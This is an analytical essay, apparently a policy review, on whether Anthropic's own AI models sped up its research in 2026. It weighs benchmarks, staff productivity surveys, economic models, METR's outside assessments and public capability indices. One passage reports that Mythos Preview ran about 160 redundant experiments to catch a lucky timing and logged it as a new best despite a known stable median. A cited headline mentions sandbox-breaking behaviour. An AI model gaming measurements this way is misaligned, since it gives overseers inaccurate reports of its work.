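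This counts against the first half of the June claim, because Mythos 5 didn't advance the frontier on the test that most resembles Anthropic's own work. But the 4.5-point gap may be due to chance. If each problem is scored as right or wrong and the two models' results are independent, the test would need about 950 problems for a gap that size to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Somewhat fewer might be enough, because both models worked on the same problems.

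Mythos 5.1 scored higher than Mythos 5 on CoBench but slightly lower than Opus 5, even though staff found it more useful than Opus 5. Anthropic thinks the result may be an artefact of the test, perhaps because Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations with the same token budget, though it doesn't think this had a large effect on the score. Anthropic may well be right that the result is an artefact, and the case resembles what happened to Opus 4.8 on the training task. Still, a developer should be wary if it trusts its staff's impressions over a test only when the test gives an unwelcome result.

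CoBench has too short a history to show a trend. Anthropic added problems between August and September, so scores from the two runs aren't directly comparable, although Anthropic thinks the effect was small. The best available comparison is between Mythos Preview, which staff began using on 24 February, and Model 2, which existed by 15 July. The score rose by 8 points in those 141 days. At that pace, it would rise the remaining 22 points to 85% in about another 13 months, around August 2027. Two models are a very weak basis for a forecast, and the true pace was faster if Model 2 was ready well before July.

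## Whether AI itself is speeding up the work

Tests like CoBench show what a model can do, and a trend line shows how fast capability is rising, but neither shows why. A developer's pace can double because it hires more researchers, buys more chips, has a good idea or hands work to its own models, and the trend line would look the same in each case. Only the last cause can compound, with better models helping to build still better ones. Anthropic therefore wants to detect AI-attributable acceleration, the part of any speed-up that AI causes by doing research and engineering.

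When Mythos Preview scored above the old trend line in April 2026, Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace of progress. Its researchers credited the advances to human work, the index reflects only past research, higher productivity doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, and early reports of discoveries by AI had proved overstated when examined.

### Who made the advances

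Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify to confirm that the AI models of the time had not given them significant help. The company calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public because the details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

The interviews are good evidence of who had the ideas, but weaker evidence of when the advances would have arrived without AI. Suppose a team invents a new training method and needs forty experiments to make it work. If AI lets the team run ten experiments a month instead of five, the method is ready in four months instead of eight. Everyone involved could still honestly credit the humans. Researchers may not think of faster debugging as significant help. The interviews also covered only gains that Anthropic could identify, so they could easily miss many small improvements.

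Anthropic's argument about early discoveries has a similar weakness. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than it had first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic admits to some selection bias, since it investigated only positive claims. The most impressive claims are also the most likely to be exaggerated, and Anthropic could not have investigated contributions that nobody noticed.

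Both arguments are about AI's role in major advances, but Anthropic thinks such advances are a small part of progress. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that paradigm-shifting ideas come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work Claude now does best. If that's right, AI could speed up research considerably just by carrying out human plans quickly and reliably, without discovering anything.

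METR (2026) similarly objected that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it. Anthropic considered this possibility in April and judged it unlikely. It argued that so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models that a dramatic acceleration would require either very broad abilities or extreme specialised ones, and that staff would notice the latter. This is a reasonable argument against a doubling, but it doesn't rule out a speed-up of 30% or 50%.

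### Why the index looks backward

Mythos Preview's index score reflects the research that went into building it, most of which came before staff could use the model. Anthropic argues that if AI did cause the jump, earlier models were responsible, and that the score doesn't show what Mythos Preview will contribute to its successors.

The point about timing is correct but not reassuring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from a nonprofit that works on AI safety, points out that if weaker models had already sped up the work a lot, stronger ones should speed it up more. Anthropic's policy also applies when the company expects a doubling, so evidence that earlier models had caused the jump would have been alarming. The argument therefore depends on the interviews. If humans made the advances, the score is no reason to expect an AI-driven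 acceleration. If AI made them, the fact that the score is backward-looking is more worrying, because newer models should speed up the work further.

### What staff reported

One survey in Anthropic's April card asked 18 employees about Mythos Preview's strengths and limitations, including whether it could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three more months of work on its scaffolding. Respondents said the model was worse than a junior colleague at managing itself through an ambiguous week-long task, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own work.

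This survey is weak evidence about acceleration. Even if the 18 respondents were a random sample, one positive answer would be consistent with anywhere from under 1% to 27% of all staff giving that answer. Anthropic didn't clarify the question with respondents this time, and suspects that the numbers would have fallen if it had, as they did for the previous model. METR reviewed the February report, which relied on a similar survey, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It recommended a larger sample and finer answer options. The main problem is that the question was about replacing staff, and a model that can't replace a junior researcher might still make senior researchers much faster.

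The other result came from asking technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. Their estimates varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times. Anthropic also describes a March poll of 130 employees from its research teams, in which the median respondent reported about four times as much output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. These are probably the same survey, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

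The true gain is probably lower. Anthropic expects it to be "somewhat lower", and METR, in its comments for the Mythos 5.1 card, suspects that staff overestimated it. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them by about 20%. The slowdown was partly due to their inexperience with AI tools, which doesn't apply to Anthropic's staff. In a later survey (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by 2 times in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

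The result also depends on what "productivity" means. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that the engineer in charge said would have taken a human four years. But Anthropic lists these among the work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so they were presumably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. Redwood Research proposes a stricter measure, based on how much faster all employees would have to do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, for the company to do equally well without AI. Redwood's rough guess for Mythos Preview is 1.55 times.

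### An estimate from code output

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, avoids self-reports by starting from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they had before 2025. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with code. In a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, research output is then

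output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The estimate barely depends on how easily code can replace other work. If other work is the bottleneck, researchers shift their time towards it, so AI must have made coding much more than eight times as fast to produce eight times the code. If code can easily replace other work, they spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The required speed-up is larger when faster coding adds less to research output, so the two effects nearly cancel out.

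The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, Kwa gets a gain of 2.3 to 2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same functionality, the range drops to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also produce a lot of code that is barely useful, which would lower the estimate, but AI probably helps with some work other than coding, which would raise it. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

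### From productivity to progress

Even if staff were four times as productive, progress wouldn't be four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. Some extra output contributes nothing. In one case Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview had finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58.

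Anthropic estimated that the productivity gain had sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two. It thought that a doubling would require a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. It didn't publish the calculation, but a simple model shows what the claim implies. Suppose that progress has a constant elasticity with respect to productivity:

progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^ε

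If productivity has to rise 40-fold to double progress, then ε = ln 2/ln 40, or about 0.19. The present multiplier is then 4^0.19, or about 1.3, so Anthropic would make about 16 months' progress in a year. This is an illustration, not Anthropic's own estimate.

Redwood Research thinks that a much smaller gain would double progress. In its model, better algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress, and faster researchers speed up only that part. The other third comes from using more computing power in training. With a productivity gain of L and no additional computing power for experiments, the model gives

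progress multiplier = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3

A fourfold productivity gain would then make progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress would take a gain of about 5.3 times. Redwood is uncertain about the exponent and considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the progress multiplier for three estimates of the productivity gain.

| Productivity gain | Constant elasticity of 0.19 | Redwood's model, exponent 0.3 | Redwood's model, exponent 0.55 | Redwood's model, exponent 0.7 |
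| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.55 (Redwood's guess) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's estimate) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 (staff reports) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Gain needed to double progress | 40 | 21 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's conclusion that AI hadn't doubled the company's progress by April holds in every case except the one that combines the highest productivity gain with the highest exponent. Its claim to be far from a doubling is much less secure, because it depends on how large a gain a doubling takes. Anthropic's staff are a long way from a 40-fold gain even by their own reports, but they may be one or two good models away from a 5.3-fold gain.

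Different assumptions could produce Anthropic's threshold of 40, though. In the example in Anthropic's policy, half of progress comes from computing power, not a third. Combining that share with an exponent of 0.3 gives a required gain of 39. Anthropic may also have allowed for diminishing returns to research effort, which Redwood's model leaves out. But no one can check whether Anthropic used such assumptions unless it publishes its calculation.

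### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which gives the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was under 1% in February and 26% in August. The index doesn't depend on staff estimating their own productivity. But Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, so the index will be too high if they overrate Claude's role.

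Directing research requires judgement as well as speed, and Anthropic has some evidence that its models' judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the human had suggested the better step. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. However, the human's choice had left room for improvement in these moments. In 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

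The share of work led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but this share doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Suppose Claude takes over 26% of the work that staff used to do, and this work no longer takes any human time. Staff can then finish the same total in 74% of the time, so their output rises by a factor of 1/0.74, or 1.35. Progress would be about 6% faster with the constant elasticity of 0.19, and about 12% faster with Redwood's central exponent. The true effect would be larger if Claude also helps with the other 74%, and smaller if much of the work it leads would not otherwise have been done.

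The effect grows quickly as the share rises. By the same calculation, a share of 50% would double output and a share of 90% would multiply it by ten. In practice, supervision takes time, and Anthropic reports that human code review is already a bottleneck. The index is therefore more useful as an early warning than as a measure of how much AI is speeding up research now.

Anthropic's capability index shows little sign of the change, which is harder to explain. From April to September, the company's released frontier models improved at roughly the old pace, while Claude went from leading almost none of the research to leading about a quarter of it. Perhaps most of that research hadn't yet reached a released model, or the work Claude led had little effect on capability. Or perhaps progress would have slowed without AI.

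### A slowdown hidden by AI

That last possibility undermines Anthropic's use of a steady overall pace to rule out acceleration by AI. Even with a perfectly precise index, the inference holds only if progress would have continued at the old pace without additional help from AI. The slope ratio is the product of two factors:

slope ratio = AI multiplier × (pace without additional AI help / old pace)

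Suppose the index had been rising by 13.6 points a year, and without AI the pace would have fallen to 6.8 because the easy improvements had run out. If AI doubles that slower pace, the index still rises by 13.6 points a year. The trend line stays straight and the slope ratio is 1, although half of the progress now depends on AI. In the same way, an AI multiplier of 1.3 would offset a slowdown of 23%, and a multiplier of 1.75 would offset one of 43%.

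According to the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes internal AI use as "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". If that is right, progress would have been slower without AI, so a straight trend line doesn't mean that AI's contribution is small.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in the Risk Report, Anthropic also says it believes AI makes its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The trend line can't confirm this, because nobody observes the pace without AI. The internal indicators behind the judgement might help, but Anthropic redacted many of them.

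The best reply on Anthropic's behalf is that the danger comes from how fast AI actually improves. If AI only keeps progress at its usual pace, governments and safety researchers have as much time to prepare as before. The policy reflects this by also measuring the doubling against the company's past pace ("beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", as SiliconANGLE quotes from the Risk Report). In the example, progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but not twice as fast as in the past, so the threshold isn't met.

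This reply works for the threshold as written, but not for its purpose. Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before progress becomes extremely fast. Without a hidden slowdown, the slope ratio would reach 2 when the AI multiplier reached 2. In the example, the ratio wouldn't reach 2 until the multiplier reached 4, so Anthropic would get its warning only when AI's contribution was twice as large. Any further increase in that contribution would then speed up overall progress unless something else slowed down again.

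A threshold based only on the observed rate of progress, like the one Anterola and colleagues propose, avoids the difficult question of what caused an acceleration, but it can't reveal a slowdown masked by AI's contribution. To detect such a slowdown, Anthropic would have to estimate how fast it would progress without AI. A randomised trial would be the most direct way, but it may no longer be practical. According to Kwa, METR found that developers' preference for using AI had become too strong for it to run another trial. Anthropic already needs an estimate of its pace without AI to apply its policy, and could publish it alongside the slope ratio.

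## Assessments by outside evaluators before release

Even if Anthropic published its estimate of progress without AI, readers would have to trust the company that it was right. Outside evaluators can check some of Anthropic's claims directly, because they test models before release. Anthropic summarises or prints their findings in the system card. METR has tested all four Mythos models, mainly to judge whether they could automate AI research. Anthropic reports in the June card that the UK's AI Security Institute and Andon Labs also tested Mythos 5, but they looked at hacking skills and behaviour, so their results are hardly relevant to the pace of progress.

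| Model | Testers of research ability | Access | Tests | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview (April) | METR, Epoch AI and unnamed partners | An early version, with severe time limits | An unpublished machine-learning task | A significant step up from earlier models |
| Mythos 5 (June) | METR | API, duration not given | 38 hard software tasks and an open-ended research task | Consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but no upper bound |
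| Mythos 5.1 (September) | METR | API for ten business days, plus data and an interview from Anthropic | Three tasks | Above trend on one task, below expert level on two |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | METR | API for ten business days | Five tasks | Consistent with Anthropic's assessment, according to Anthropic |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | METR | An early version | Apparently few | A substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks |

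(With API access, testers send requests to the model over the internet, much as a paying customer would.)

### Four of five insights

In the April card, Anthropic describes one outside test of Mythos Preview's research ability in detail, without saying who ran it. The testers gave the model a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution and counted how many of the solution's five key insights it rediscovered. Mythos Preview found four and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to think of, test and implement those four insights. They based this estimate on people's work on a simplified version of the task, since nobody had attempted the full one as a baseline.

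The count alone is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better. If the two models were equally good and all the insights equally hard, the newer model would do at least this much better by chance about a quarter of the time. But the researchers who designed the task also read Mythos Preview's transcripts and saw it test hypotheses, debug failures and reason competently about a complex problem. They considered it a significant step up in usefulness for real research, but warned that the task may be unusually easy to automate because it was well defined and gave quick, clear feedback.

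Mythos Preview missed the last insight partly because it ran out of time. It also judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Anthropic treats the results as a lower bound because each experiment took so long that the testers could run only a few.

A lower bound can support a claim that a model is ahead of its predecessors, or above the trend, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview. It can't show that a model is merely on trend, because the model may be more capable than its score indicates. The outside hacking tests in April had the same limitation. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the result doesn't show the most it can do.

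Anthropic attributed the advances behind the April jump to humans, and it also gave outside reviewers details of the research. The card refers readers to its section on external testing for this review, but that section gives no conclusion from the reviewers about who made the advances.

### What "consistent with" the trend establishes

By June, Anthropic was claiming that its new model was on trend, so it needed evidence of an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR tried to find one quickly with a minimal set of tests. It ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them about AI research, and on a separate open-ended research task. In its text in Anthropic's card, METR says it could not establish an upper bound and would need more hard tasks to do so. The same shortage of hard tasks affects METR's published time horizons.

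METR nevertheless called its results "consistent with [Mythos 5] representing a roughly on-trend capability advancement". A result is consistent with a hypothesis if it would be unsurprising were the hypothesis true. It is evidence for the hypothesis only to the extent that it would be less likely if the alternatives were true.

METR didn't give the number of tasks Mythos 5 solved, but an invented score shows how little 38 tasks can reveal. At Anthropic's old pace, Mythos 5 should have gained 2.3 index points on Mythos Preview, and at twice that pace 4.7. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, gives a rule of thumb that a gain of five points roughly doubles the chance of success on a given task. (It must really be the odds that double, since an 80% chance can't.) The extra 2.4 points would then multiply the odds by

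2^(2.4/5) ≈ 1.4

If an on-trend model would solve 80% of the tasks, or about 30 of 38, its odds of solving a task are 4 to 1. A model that had improved twice as fast would have odds 1.4 times as high, or 5.6 to 1, and would solve 85% of the tasks, or about 32. With one attempt per task, the standard error of the count is about 2.5 tasks, which is more than the difference of about two tasks between the models.

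If you had thought there was a 20% chance that the pace had doubled, even a score of exactly 30 should therefore lower your estimate only to about 14%. METR would need roughly 270 tasks of this difficulty for the difference to reach the usual 95% level, even if it knew exactly how many an on-trend model should solve. Easier tasks would be even less informative, because both models would solve nearly all of them.

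METR also based its judgement on "a small amount of additional evidence" from Anthropic, which suggested that the on-trend reading was correct. METR doesn't describe this evidence. If it included the index scores, METR's finding and Anthropic's trend analysis rest partly on the same evidence, and a reader shouldn't treat them as fully independent.

The tests better support the claim that Mythos 5 advances the frontier. The model generally did better than an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. The comparison with Mythos Preview may slightly overstate the improvement, since an early checkpoint is often weaker than the finished model.

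METR also thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On the open-ended research task, the model had also focused on the wrong measures of success and the wrong information. These mistakes are more informative than the score because such weaknesses would matter in real research. METR added that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

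In the executive summary, Anthropic says that METR's testing was "consistent with" the company's conclusion that Mythos 5 is well below its human engineers and on the expected trend line. METR only failed to find evidence against the trend, using a test that would probably have missed a doubling, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that METR had confirmed it.

### Above trend on one task

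METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic to assess Mythos 5.1. According to METR's text in the September card, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI's effect on the company's research. METR also ran three tests of its own, using ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible.

Readers of the card see only Mythos 5.1's combined index score, which is based on 46 benchmarks. METR had the individual scores, so it could judge whether Anthropic's interpretation was reasonable. But it could hardly have rerun 212 benchmarks in ten days, and it had no obvious way to tell whether Anthropic had left any out.

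METR's own tests gave a mixed picture:

- **Budget NanoGPT Speedrun** is a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5.
- **Sunlight** requires a model to carry out open-ended research and write a report. Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level.
- **Language Model Conceptual Argumentation** tests reasoning about conceptual arguments. Here, too, the model was below expert level.

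METR concluded that the speedrun result was consistent with an above-trend increase in specific abilities relevant to AI research. "Consistent with" is as weak a claim here as it was in June, and METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models specifically for tasks like this one. The result is still useful because Anthropic had stopped running its older suite of research tasks, which included a similar task.

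METR suspected that Mythos 5.1's strengths weren't enough to automate AI research or drastically accelerate it. METR thinks feedback is scarcer and more expensive in much real research than in a speedrun, so researchers have to predict which experiments are worth running. The model was weakest on the two tests that required the most judgement, and the Anthropic employee METR interviewed had the same impression.

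The executive summary does not mention the above-trend result. In it, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up the company's research is "in line with current trends", and that METR's findings were consistent with its assessment. That fairly describes METR's view on full automation, but the only trend METR mentioned in its conclusions was one that the model might have exceeded.

METR said it did not verify whether Mythos 5.1 complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, assess how the company calculates productivity gains or their effect on progress, or estimate how much the model would speed up research. It also used a source it couldn't disclose to become more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. That source supplied the evidence that was missing in June, but outsiders can't evaluate it.

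These assessments still provide evidence that Anthropic's index can't. METR chose its own tasks, so its results don't depend on which benchmarks Anthropic tracks. The outside tests in April, June and September used quite different tasks but found the same weakness in research judgement. This weakness matters for the trend because an index made mostly of tests with clear answers can rise faster than a model's ability to do research.

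### The cards for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Three weeks later, METR tested Opus 5.5 under similar conditions, with ten business days of API access and five tasks. METR (2026) says it wanted to know whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. The second question concerns the pace of work across the company, which testing one model can hardly show. METR again did not check compliance with Anthropic's thresholds. METR worked unpaid and wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

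The AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). METR called the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", according to the card, as quoted by thezvi. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate Anthropic's research, but was uncertain.

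METR's text again includes results that seem to come from Anthropic. In one, the model solves a clear majority of a set of unpublished research tasks, each representing about a month of academic work. thezvi has the impression that METR could run few tests of its own. METR also had an early version that was better at AI research than the released model, so its findings may overstate what Mythos 5.2 can do. thezvi finds it plausible that Anthropic weakened the released version to stay below its threshold. I doubt it, because the threshold also covers what Anthropic expects from future models, and the company declared the threshold met a day after the release.

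By then, Anthropic had reported in the Mythos 5.2 card that a change of slope fit its index scores better than the one-time jump it had previously reported. It estimated the slope ratio at 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and the ratio was 2 or more in 32 of 100 refits. METR's speedrun result in September looks more significant in hindsight, but it came from one task that Anthropic may have trained for, which was not enough to establish a change of slope.

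### What METR could see from inside

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, and Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 came out during that time. With this access, it reached a much stronger conclusion than appears in either model's card. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, Infobae reports. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

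The internal data included models that no pre-release test had covered. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. A pre-release test covers one model that the developer has decided to sell, so if the strongest models stay inside the company, such tests can miss an acceleration for months, however good the tasks are. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report and found that the public one understated the acceleration.

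Better access didn't remove every limit. METR warned that the index might exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. It also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster too.

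In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the METR employees can publish their findings without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

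## Public measures of the same models

Few people will ever see Anthropic's internal data, but several organisations publish measures of the company's models, using tests that Anthropic doesn't choose. These measures also cover other developers' models, so they can show whether a Claude model is ahead of the whole industry's trend or only of Anthropic's. Their main drawback is that they rarely include unreleased models.

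### Two trend lines on the public index

The broadest public measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI reports that the highest score by any developer's model has risen by a steady 14 points a year since OpenAI's first reasoning models came out in September 2024. In another analysis, Epoch AI found a rise of about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before then.

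A least-squares line through the Epoch scores of the nine Claude models that set a company record, from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6, rises 14.0 points a year, compared with 14.2 for a line through the thirteen models in Epoch's frontier series since September 2024. Claude's line is about four points lower, so Claude models typically reached a given score three to four months after the industry's frontier did. The table compares Anthropic's main 2026 releases with each line.

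| Model | Released | Public ECI | 90% interval | Against the Claude line | Against the industry line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 154.98 | 153.30 to 156.55 | +1.9 | −2.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.93 | 154.11 to 157.74 | +0.1 | −3.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.73 | 155.63 to 159.77 | +0.3 | −3.8 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.48 | 159.33 to 165.76 | +4.6 | +0.5 |
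| Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.59 | 158.91 to 164.69 | +2.0 | −2.1 |

Fable 5, the general-use form of Mythos 5, is well above the Claude trend line and almost exactly on the industry trend line. Anthropic had trailed the industry frontier by a steady distance, then closed the gap in one step, which didn't require the frontier to move any faster.

The public scores also support Anthropic's account of its own trend. On both the public index and Anthropic's, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are close to the old trend line and the Mythos-class model is well above it. The public index uses a different set of benchmarks, so Anthropic's choice of tests probably doesn't explain the jump.

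Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general release, so its public score is harder to establish. *How good is Mythos?*, an essay from May 2026, estimates the score from the benchmark results in Anthropic's card and Epoch's public code. The estimate is 160.35 with Epoch's choice of benchmarks and 161.5 with a few substitutions. Either figure puts Mythos Preview one or two months ahead of the industry's trend, with an uncertainty range from one month behind to four and a half months ahead. On Anthropic's index, the essay finds the model five to seven months ahead of earlier Claude models.

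Even one or two months may be too many, because the essay dates every other model by its general release but has to date Mythos Preview by its announcement. Mythos Preview may also have memorised some of the solutions to SWE-bench Pro, a programming test included in the higher estimate. Leaving that test out lowers the estimate by 0.9 points.

If Anthropic was catching up, the April jump could have been a one-time event. A developer that reaches the frontier can no longer gain by catching up, and it needs to improve by only the industry's usual 14 points a year to stay there. This explanation fits the models released by the summer, but not the faster progress METR later found in Anthropic's unreleased models.

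The public index is better for testing whether the whole industry sped up. If the industry's pace had doubled on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the frontier would have reached about 168 points by 24 July. No model released by 2 August scored above Fable 5's 162.48. That is fairly strong evidence against an industry-wide doubling in the spring, at least among released models. It is little evidence for or against a smaller speed-up. At 1.4 times the old pace, METR's later estimate for several laboratories together, the frontier would have gained less than two extra points between April and late July.

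### Why METR's time horizon can't show a bend

METR estimated that Mythos Preview's time horizon at a 50% success rate was at least 16 hours, with a wide uncertainty interval. This estimate can't show whether progress has sped up. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR's estimate is consistent both with time horizons doubling every four months, which would put the next frontier model at about 17 hours by April, and with twice that pace, which would put it at 24 hours.

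METR's suite has too few long tasks. Anterola and colleagues noted that by May 2026 it had only a few tasks left that frontier models couldn't complete. Suppose a suite's ten longest tasks each take 16 hours, and each model solves 80% of the tasks that are a fifth as long as its time horizon. A model with a 20-hour horizon should then solve about 5.5 of the ten, and a model with a 40-hour horizon about 6.9. The standard error of each count is about 1.5 tasks, so one model could easily have twice the horizon of the other without doing noticeably better on these tasks.

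Shorter tasks are even less useful for telling the two models apart. On one-hour tasks, they would score about 93% and 96%, and a few faulty tasks could hide the difference.

A suite in this state can also create a false plateau. If every new model gets a result of "at least 16 hours", the chart goes flat no matter how fast the models improve. The suite could still measure a change of pace in October 2024, when frontier models failed most of the long tasks. Epoch AI finds that growth in time horizons sped up by 40% at that point.

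### On trend overall, ahead in hacking

An overall index can also miss a jump in one field. In May, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded the trends in its cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a separate index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

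These results are compatible with Mythos Preview being only a month or two ahead on the general index. If cyber tests make up a tenth of an index by weight, a model seven months ahead in hacking and on trend in everything else would be only about three weeks ahead overall. A developer could truthfully report that such a model was on trend, but a reader worried about cyberattacks would learn almost nothing from that report.

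*How good is Mythos?* had found a much smaller lead in hacking. Its pooled estimate of Mythos Preview's lead over the cyber trend was only about three weeks, and even the top of its range, 2.6 months, was below the bottom of Epoch's range. One reason is that some outside testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger.

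The other reason is that the essay's best evidence against a large jump came from CyberGym, a test that Epoch AI suspects is essentially saturated. CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce known software flaws, and Mythos Preview scored 83.1% while GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Frontier models can crash the software at least 95% of the time, but a crash counts only if it comes from the assigned flaw, and the instructions don't make that very clear. Harder tests that came out later show a clear gap between the two models. Epoch's estimate is therefore the better one, though its interval is wide because it depends heavily on a few tests.

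The UK institute's simulated network attacks show how the choice of score can exaggerate or hide a jump. *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt on the simulated corporate network before Mythos Preview first completed the whole attack. Counting only complete attacks therefore makes the improvement look more sudden than it was. The later results are more impressive. Mythos Preview's success rate on this attack rose from 3 of 10 attempts to 6 of 10 in a newer evaluation. The April version also completed a harder attack that no other model had completed, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

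Even within hacking, the evidence of a jump covers only some tasks. Most of Epoch's benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. For finding new weaknesses, Epoch has no unsaturated benchmark, so it counts the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations recorded. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, so much of the increase may have come from more searching. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, got only one minor vulnerability from Mythos Preview.

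Mythos 5 improved only modestly on these results. On one test of complete cyberattacks, it succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's general index also shows a large gain followed by a small one.

### TasteVal's search for a break

The threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI research, so hacking skill has little to do with it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a skill much closer to the threshold, "experimental research taste", which is the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

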